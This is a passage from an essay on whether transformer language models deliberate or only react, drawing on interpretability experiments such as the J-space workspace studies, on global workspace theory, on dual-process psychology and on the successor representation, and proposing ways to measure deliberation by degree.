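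The limit applies to problems of unbounded size. A model with 60 layers might follow the cups through ten shuffles, just as the models in *The Depth Ceiling* found routes of five to seven steps without writing anything down. The theorem also doesn't restrict how many options a pass can compare, so it is a much greater obstacle to following one option a long way than to considering many short ones. If a prompt lists a thousand routes with the toll for each road, a constant-depth circuit can add up every route's tolls at the same time and find the lowest total.

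In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can follow the cups, and find out whether a route exists, if its number of layers grows with just the logarithm of the input's length. To follow the cups, it can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 shuffles shrinks to 512, then 256, and reaches a single overall shuffle after ten rounds. Doubling the number of shuffles adds only one round. Their construction repeats the same layers for each round, so it also has a way back to earlier layers, which a standard transformer lacks.

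A model that writes out its reasoning can carry out more steps in sequence than its layers allow in a single pass, because later passes take the earlier results as input and can process them through every layer. Other methods feed intermediate results back without writing out the reasoning. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to form intermediate states as it processes its input in chunks. The method did about as well as written reasoning on two kinds of two-step question, and its accuracy was more than 20% and 7% higher than that of other methods that don't write out their reasoning.

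### The comparison with global workspace theory

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a workspace from a theory of human consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them. People can report this information and reason with it, but they are unaware of the rest of the brain's processing. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences. The fourth mark depends on whether many processes can read and use the same contents.

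They tested this with prompts that asked for different facts about one thing, such as France's capital, language and continent. In each prompt they made the same swap, from France to China for example, and checked whether the model gave the matching fact about China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. The swap usually failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, as number words often were. So several processes can read the same direction, but the lens doesn't always find it.

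The model's weights are consistent with a reusable workspace. A feed-forward block in the middle layers amplifies J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. A small group of attention heads copies these directions between positions especially faithfully. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of heads by this measure, the rate at which the model reported a concept planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads didn't reduce the rate.

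Other processes don't rely on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the most active J-space directions cut accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. This is much like the division in Baars's theory between flexible reasoning and automatic processing.

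The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of the theory, welcomed the results. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace, but also important differences. Patrick Butlin and three other specialists in AI consciousness were more cautious in the same set of reviews. They accept that some of the model's representations are unusually accessible but doubt that the paper has shown that these form a single workspace. Different groups of representations might reach different processes by separate mechanisms. The lens would also tend to find directions with wide effects, because it selects them by their influence on what the model writes.

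#### Limited capacity

A workspace in Baars's sense has to be small, so that it holds only a selection of the available information. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 J-space directions are active, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Dehaene and Naccache note that human working memory holds only three or four items. But several directions can belong to one idea, so there are probably far fewer than 25 separate ideas.

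Gurnee and colleagues tested this with lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few, so it had evidently represented the category rather than the individual words.

These limits apply to each position separately. The attention heads can also retrieve what earlier positions stored, and a longer text gives them more to retrieve. A person may forget the first plan while imagining the second, but a transformer may still have the first in its cache.

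When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens within a few words. The model had stopped bringing them forward to new positions, which has the same effect on later words as clearing them. The old vectors stay as they were, because each new word has its own position with a new vector.

#### Competition for entry

In the version of the theory that Dehaene and Naccache support, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, a process they call ignition. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this by replacing a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In the early layers, the model's state shifted smoothly as they changed the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Dehaene and Naccache had criticised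 an earlier draft for lacking such evidence, and they treated this result as a partial answer.

Ignition is not evidence of deliberation, however, because Sloman's winner-takes-all network would show something similar. Ignition could even hinder deliberation, since a mechanism that compares options must keep at least two available, together or in turn.

A test with two options suggests that the J-space may contain mainly the option the model chooses. According to the prompt, the model's last choice had been A and the outcome had made it happy or sad. The model then had to repeat the choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strongly present in the lens. Swapping the two strategies reversed the model's choice, so the J-space held a decision that the model then acted on. If the model weighed the two strategies against each other, it did so earlier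 or in a form that the lens doesn't show.

#### Re-entry

In the brain, the processes that receive a broadcast can send their results back to the workspace, and the cycle can continue for as long as the task requires. A transformer's forward pass has no such loop. Dehaene and Naccache say that it works only in a "reactive mode", meaning that it is active only in response to input. Sloman used the word differently. In Dehaene and Naccache's sense, a chess program that runs only when someone enters a position would also count as reactive.

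Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can imitate a loop for as many cycles as there are layers. A loop applies the same weights every time, and a stack could do the same if all its layers had identical weights. But the layers of a trained transformer have different weights, so a process available at one depth may be missing at another.

Another experiment shows that a model can use the same content differently at different layers. Dehaene and Naccache had suggested a test in which the model reads a passage that hints at France without naming it, then has to name either France or a different country. Removing the "France" direction from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to write "France" in both tasks. Removing it from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but the model wrote "France" about five times as often when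 it had to name a different country. The earlier layers apparently use "France" to keep the word out of the answer, and the later ones use it to write the word. A person could use the content for either purpose at any moment, whereas in the transformer each use occurs at a particular stage of the forward pass.

### From reading a store to using it

A process that receives a message from a shared store may do very little with it. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) designed a test that distinguishes using a message from passing it on. They built a small language model with separate modules that exchange information only through a workspace. One module has information about who holds each object, and another has information about where each person is. To locate the football, the model has to combine the two.

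In their example, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. He and Wu ran the model on this problem but replaced the first module's message with one from another problem, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The answer shows what the second module did:

| What the second module did | Answer |
|---|---|
| It ignored the message | Room |
| It passed on an answer that the message already contained | Kitchen |
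| It took "Bill" from the message and looked him up in its own records | Hospital |

Their main models answered "hospital", or its equivalent, in 97% of cases. But another model made almost no use of its workspace. Two others shared a design and differed only in their training data, yet one passed on finished answers and the other combined the message with its own records. Cutting off the workspace would not have distinguished these two, because both depended on it. Building a workspace into an architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model will use it as one.

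The model built by He and Wu also has the loop that a transformer lacks. Its modules exchange messages over four rounds before each token, so one module's message can change what another looks up in the next round. When the researchers undid only that change in lookup, the model went back to its original answer in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

Having a store that the network can revise doesn't guarantee that it will use the contents well, either. Mamba models, an alternative to transformers, carry a state s from one token to the next and update it each time:

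s_new = A s_old + B x

Here x comes from the current token, and A and B determine how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new input to add. Unlike the cache, this store changes with every token. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) adapted the Jacobian lens to this store and could often read intermediate concepts there that were harder to find in the residual stream. But when they changed those concepts in two-step questions, the models often gave the new concept as the answer instead of using it for the second step. For example, if the concept was changed from Brazil to Mexico in a question about a country's language, such a model would answer "Mexico" instead of "Spanish".

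None of these experiments tests whether a transformer clears a store and reuses it for another option, but the toll problem could. Suppose each of two routes has several tolls, and the model has to identify the cheaper route. An experimenter would look for a set of directions at one position that holds the running total for the first route in earlier layers and for the second route in later ones. Changing those directions in the earlier layers should alter the model's estimate of the first route only, and changing them in the later layers should alter its estimate of the second.

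A transformer could easily fail this test and still compare the routes. It could add up the first route's tolls at one position and the second's at another, at the same time, and compare the totals in a later layer. A longer prompt gives a transformer more positions but no more layers, which favors working on the options in parallel.

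## Whether the distinction is a matter of degree

A transformer could compare two routes without having a workspace it can clear, or link names to jobs without comparing two ways of assigning the jobs. Even a single mark of deliberation can be partly present. When Li and Webb trained networks on words with fixed roles, swapping the tags changed the answer 44% of the time. Results like these make it hard to sort mechanisms into reactive and deliberative ones.

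Whether the distinction is a matter of degree has four possible answers. There may be a sharp line between reactive and deliberative mechanisms. Deliberation may vary along a single scale. It may be a profile of several separate quantities, like a patient's weight, pulse and blood pressure. Or a mechanism may be reactive at one level of description and deliberative at another.

People give a similar range of answers about intelligence. Luc Beaudoin, who wrote a doctoral thesis under Sloman, sorts them into binary, scalar, multidimensional and architectural conceptions in *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?* (2026). Beaudoin's earlier essay, *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, argues that people who debate the yes-or-no question soon talk past each other. A yes-or-no judgement is still useful in some cases, such as when a clinician must decide whether a patient can consent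 to treatment. A score such as IQ allows finer comparisons, but two people with the same score can have quite different strengths. A profile shows those strengths separately, but it could still give the same planning score to a system that builds and revises alternative futures and to one that has only learned regularities that lead to equally good plans.

Under the architectural conception, systems differ in which mechanisms they have and how those mechanisms are connected. Some of these differences are quantitative, such as how far ahead two planners can search, but others are not. Beaudoin points out that a system with no scheduling mechanism does no scheduling at all, rather than a small amount. He thinks the four conceptions address different questions, so we needn't pick one. But the claim that a transformer "deliberates a little" makes sense only if deliberation can vary in degree.

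### The case for a sharp line

In the 2008 paper, Sloman suggested that anyone retracing evolution should look for major design discontinuities and compare the designs, and the demands on them, before and after each one. One candidate is the step from filling in structures of a fixed form to building structures whose form is not fixed. Sloman placed most neural networks before this step in the same paper.

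Suppose a robot's plans have ten slots, each holding one action. Adding ten more slots allows longer plans, but none with 21 actions, and none with a different action for when the door is locked. A second robot uses a rule: a plan is either one action, or one action followed by a plan. This rule covers plans of every length, and one more clause would let a plan branch. Adding slots to the first robot never produces the second robot's rule, so on this argument a system either has such a rule or lacks it.

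No physical system can build structures of unlimited size. The second robot eventually runs out of memory, and most people can't follow the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped". The distinction must therefore depend on what extra memory would do. With more memory, the second robot could make longer plans using the rule it already has, while the first would need a new format to do the same.

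By this standard a transformer is a mixed case. A longer text gives it more positions, which the same attention heads can use to link more names to values, though less reliably. Deeper nesting may require more layers, and a standard transformer can't use an extra layer until that layer has been trained. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, is closer to the second robot.

Training blurs the line too, since Exoo and colleagues' network learned to look up most letters long before it could reliably look up b. But an intermediate result can arise in two ways. A network that switches its answer in 44% of tests might use abstract tags on some inputs and another method on the rest, or it might use one mechanism throughout, in which the tags have a partial influence. The average doesn't distinguish these possibilities, but an experimenter could do so by measuring how far each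 swap moves the score of the new answer relative to the old one. Two clusters of results would suggest two mechanisms, which is compatible with a sharp line, while a single cluster in the middle would suggest an intermediate mechanism.

### The case for a single scale

Most of Sloman's remarks suggest that the distinction is a matter of degree. He held that intermediate designs exist and need study. In the 2001 paper, he wrote that the boundaries between the layers of an architecture need not be sharp in every implementation, and that some of the divisions are a matter of taste, since some authors would separate reflexes from the rest of the reactive layer. He also expected the deliberative mechanisms of different animals to vary enormously in richness and flexibility. If deliberation did begin with a copy of an associative memory that changed gradually, some intermediate animals would have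 been hard to classify as reactive or deliberative.

A simple formula shows how one scale could connect competition with comparison:

score(option) = (1 − w) × cue strength + w × value of represented outcome

When w is 0, the option with the strongest cue wins, as in Sloman's winner-takes-all network. When w is 1, only the outcomes matter. Suppose road B has a cue strength of 6 and an outcome worth 2, while C has a cue strength of 2 and an outcome worth 8. B scores 6 − 4w and C scores 2 + 6w, so C overtakes B when w passes 0.4. Someone who saw only the choices would think the mechanism had suddenly changed at that point, although the influence of outcomes had been growing steadily.

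The formula also has a sharp boundary at w = 0, where the mechanism ignores outcomes. Raising w to 0.01 makes the mechanism use them, even though neither choice in this example changes. The value of w is meaningful only if the mechanism already represents where both roads lead. The scale can measure how strongly a mechanism compares its options, but raising w can't make a mechanism represent outcomes if it doesn't already.

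A distinction can be useful even if its boundary is fuzzy. In the 2008 paper, Sloman discussed a case from perception, in which an observer judges whether a moving pencil will enter a mug. From some starting positions it certainly will, from others it certainly won't, and in between the observer can't be sure. Similarly, a chess program that searches is clearly deliberative and a thermostat is clearly reactive, even if many mechanisms between them are hard to classify.

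### What it would cost to store every reaction

Reactive and deliberative mechanisms may also differ in the physical resources needed to build them. Sloman guessed that a purely reactive human-like creature would need a brain too large to fit in the physical universe. He therefore thought that reactive rules being enough in principle proved nothing about what works in practice.

An agent with 10 options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions. At one byte per sequence, a list of them would fill 100 million one-terabyte drives. With 80 steps there are 10⁸⁰ sequences, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

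But this count overstates the advantage of deliberation. An agent that checked a billion sequences per second would need more than 3,000 years to check 10²⁰ of them, so deliberation helps only if it can skip most of them, for example by dropping a whole branch after one bad step. A reactive agent also doesn't have to store sequences. On a fixed map, it can store one next step for each combination of place and goal. A map of 300 places, the size that Feng and colleagues used, has 89,700 such combinations, however many routes run through it.

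Storing a response for every situation becomes infeasible as the number of possible situations grows. Between 16 places there are 240 possible one-way roads. Each may or may not exist, so there are 2²⁴⁰, or about 10⁷², possible maps. An agent can reduce the problem by ignoring much of what goes on around it. Joanna Bryson tested this in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, using a complex, hostile simulated world. She compared an architecture that attended selectively with one that used all its information all the time, which had done best in earlier tests there. She found that an agent can ignore significant parts of its environment while it pursues a more important goal and still do very well.

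A trained network that generalises also avoids the storage problem. Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer solved nearly all the new maps it was given, so it can't have stored the answers. This doesn't show that it deliberated, because it worked backwards from the goal, which doesn't involve considering alternatives. Both this transformer and Exoo and colleagues' addition network save storage by applying a general procedure to varying contents.

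Sloman's argument therefore supports the marks of binding and a reusable workspace more than it supports alternatives and their comparison. It supports comparison mainly for problems with no such shortcut. The 3-SAT problems that Huang and colleagues used may be an example, since the work required by every known general method can grow rapidly with the size of the problem. But their problems had only seven true-or-false variables, so a network might be able to test all 128 combinations in parallel.

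### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists have argued for decades about a similar divide between fast, automatic thinking, often called System 1, and slow, effortful thinking, called System 2. *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008) lists 22 pairs of attributes that theorists had used to contrast the two, such as rapid and slow, associative and rule-based, or old and recent in evolution. If the mind had two such systems, the attributes of each should occur together.

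Evans concluded that the two systems don't divide neatly into an ancient System 1 shared with other animals and a recent System 2 unique to humans. People tend to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion, and theorists had blamed this bias on the ancient System 1. But brain imaging linked it to the prefrontal cortex, which is most developed in modern humans. Rodents also have some of the higher-order control that theorists had attributed only to people. Evans suggested that System 2 is "uniquely developed, rather than uniquely present" in humans.

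He proposed a single criterion instead. A type 2 process needs access to a central working memory of limited capacity, and a type 1 process does not. This explains why type 2 thinking is slow and sequential, and why it gets worse when a person has to remember something else at the same time. The criterion doesn't imply that type 2 thinking follows rules or that only humans do it.

The criterion makes type 1 a category for everything left over, including inborn perceptual abilities, learned associations and practised habits. Evans acknowledged that sceptics might see little in the theory beyond one conscious working memory "and everything else". The word "reactive" also risks becoming a label for whatever is left over. It covers a stored entry, an attention head that copies the place next to the goal and a circuit that works backwards for five steps, which have little in common except that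 none compares possible futures.

Speed doesn't help classify a forward pass, because every pass goes through the same number of layers. Working memory is more promising. When the most active J-space directions were removed, Claude lost its two-step reasoning but could still classify sentiment. Evans's working-memory criterion predicts this kind of split. But a pocket calculator also needs temporary storage, so the criterion would count as deliberative many processes that involve no choice between options.

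Later experiments on people make even this distinction look less sharp. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* (2023) describes studies in which participants who had to reason under time pressure or a memory load gave analytical answers only slightly less often than without these constraints. In other studies, participants answered quickly and then could reconsider. Most who ended up with the analytical answer had given it the first time.

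*Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (Forst and Glöckner, 2026) directly tested whether intuition and deliberation use different processes. The 128 participants made 60 choices between two stocks, using predictions from four experts with known track records. About half were told to decide quickly and intuitively, and the others to take their time and reflect.

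A simpler problem with three experts shows how the rival models work. Suppose one expert has been right 80 times out of 100 and recommends stock A, while two others, right 70 and 65 times, recommend stock B. The first model follows only the best expert and chooses A, while the second counts votes and chooses B. The third adds up how far each expert's accuracy exceeds the 0.50 expected from guessing, which gives A 0.30 and B 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35, so it chooses B. These three models are all step-by-step rules. The fourth is a network in which the experts' predictions excite or inhibit the two stocks, and activation spreads back and forth until the network settles on one of them.

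The network model fitted most participants best in both groups. Those who reflected took longer and made better choices, but they showed no shift towards step-by-step rules. In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, Glöckner and Jekel (2026) found much the same among 249 people who differed in how readily they reflect. The more reflective people chose more rationally, but the same kind of network fitted both them and the less reflective people.

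Glöckner and Jekel treat intuition and deliberation as the same basic process if one model can capture both with gradual changes to its parameters. They allow that the two may differ in kind in other ways, such as whether people are aware of how they reached a decision.

This is good evidence that slow thinking isn't always a different process from fast thinking. We can learn less from it about deliberation in Sloman's sense, because the participants had all the evidence on the screen and didn't need to imagine a sequence of events. The model that fitted them best also resembles the winner-takes-all network, so perhaps neither group was more than proto-deliberative. Nor does a shared model rule out a difference in kind, since the formula with w covers both a mechanism that ignores outcomes and one that depends on them.

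### Between habit and planning

Researchers who study learning from rewards draw another line, between model-free and model-based choice. A model-free agent stores a value for each action, based on how well it has turned out. A model-based agent stores how the world works and uses this to predict what each action would lead to. In 1993, Peter Dayan described something in between, the successor representation. It stores how often the agent can expect to visit each place after starting from a given one:

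M(s, s′) = expected sum of γᵗ over all visits to s′, where t is the number of steps from s

value(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × reward(s′), summed over all places s′

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later visits less weight. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent at A can follow A–B–H–D to a reward of 10 at D or A–C–J–E to a reward of 4 at E. D is two steps from B, so M(B, D) is 0.9² = 0.81 and B is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. C is worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, so the agent goes to B.

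Now suppose the agent finds itself at E and discovers that the reward there has risen to 20. The stored visits are still correct, and multiplying them by the new reward makes C worth 16.2, so the agent switches to C without walking the route again. In a different change, the rewards stay the same but H now leads to E and J to D. The agent learns this by starting at H and at J. It corrects its predictions for those two places, but its predictions for B and C still describe the old roads, and it goes to B. The right answer is C in both cases:

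| Mechanism | Choice after E's reward rises | Choice after the roads change |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | B | B |
| Successor representation | C | B |
| Model-based | C | C |

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues ran this kind of test on people, in *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning*. Participants learned several routes to rewards, then learned that either the rewards or the routes had changed, without returning to the start, and then chose a starting point. They adapted to both kinds of change, but better to changed rewards than to changed routes. A purely model-based chooser should do equally well on both, so the results suggest that people combine stored predictions with some model-based computation.

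The successor representation lies between habit and planning, but it isn't a weaker form of planning. It adapts perfectly when the value of an outcome changes, but fails completely when a road changes. It has a minimal form of the mark of comparison, since its scores depend on represented outcomes and their current worth. But it builds no possible futures when it chooses, so it is reactive on the definition used here. Its horizon does vary by degree. With γ at 0.9, a visit ten steps away counts for 0.35, and with γ at 0.5 it counts for only 0.001. A longer horizon doesn't let it use a changed road, so a single scale from reactive to deliberative would conflate two different properties.

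### Reactive parts and deliberative wholes

Sloman also pointed out that deliberative processes are implemented in reactive ones, as a chess program is in logic gates. It is fully correct to describe the computer running the program as deliberative, and also as reactive, so it would be odd to call it half deliberative. On this view, whether a forward pass is reactive or deliberative depends on how the pass is described.

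If any description is allowed, every system could be called deliberative. A thermostat could be described as considering whether to heat the room or leave it cold, and preferring to heat it. To prevent this, a description should identify the internal states that represent where each option leads, and correctly predict what happens when someone changes them. If a programmer changes the chess program's stored evaluation of one line, the program's move can change as the description predicts. The thermostat has no internal state that represents what a cold room would lead to, so its description fails this test.

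With this condition in place, the level of description is more useful for deciding where to look than as an alternative to the other three answers. For example, Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer does not compare outcomes at the level of single attention heads or at the higher level where the heads together build trails.

### Measuring each mark by degree

A profile fits the evidence better than a single scale, because the marks can come apart. It also leaves room for sharp lines, since any of the quantities in it can be zero. Each mark would need its own measure, based on interventions where possible:

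| Mark | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Hypothetical alternatives | How many unchosen options the mechanism represents, and how many steps along each one a changed record still affects that option's score |
| Comparison | How much an option's score changes when its represented outcome gets better or worse, and whether the effect is the same for every option |
| Variable binding | The longest list and the deepest nesting at which exchanging the tags still exchanges the answers |
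| Reusable workspace | How many processes can use the same content, and how often the same store can take new content within one pass |

Testing whether the network compares the roads requires measuring how tolls affect both roads' scores. If adding 2 to each recorded toll lowered B's score by 1.0 but C's by only 0.1, the network could easily choose the more expensive road, because tolls on C would barely affect its choice.

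It would be tempting to convert the four results to a scale from 0 to 1 and add them up. Here are rough scores for the pocket calculator and for a simple device that compares the tolls on two roads, with one permanent slot for each road:

| Mechanism | Alternatives | Comparison | Binding | Workspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two-road device | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

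The totals are equal, but only the two-road device compares options. Giving comparison more weight would separate these two, but in a sum, a high score on one mark can still offset a low score on another, even though binding can't make up for having nothing to compare. Multiplying the scores for alternatives and comparison would give zero when either was missing. But 0.9 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.6 both equal 0.36, so a network that represents many options and weighs them badly would get the same score as one that represents fewer and weighs them better.

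A total can also include abilities that never work together. A network might represent unchosen moves in chess puzzles and bind names in lists of people without being able to do both in one problem. The experimenter should therefore measure all four marks on the same prompts and check that the alternatives found by one test are the ones whose outcomes affect the choice in another.

Sloman recommended comparing designs through structured descriptions of their strengths and weaknesses under various conditions, as the more useful consumer reports do, and thought the assessment need not produce a number. For example, a researcher might report that on maps with three branches of up to four roads, a forward pass represents where two of the branches end and follows the cheaper one when an experimenter changes the recorded tolls, but fails to keep track of the tolls when two branches share a road.
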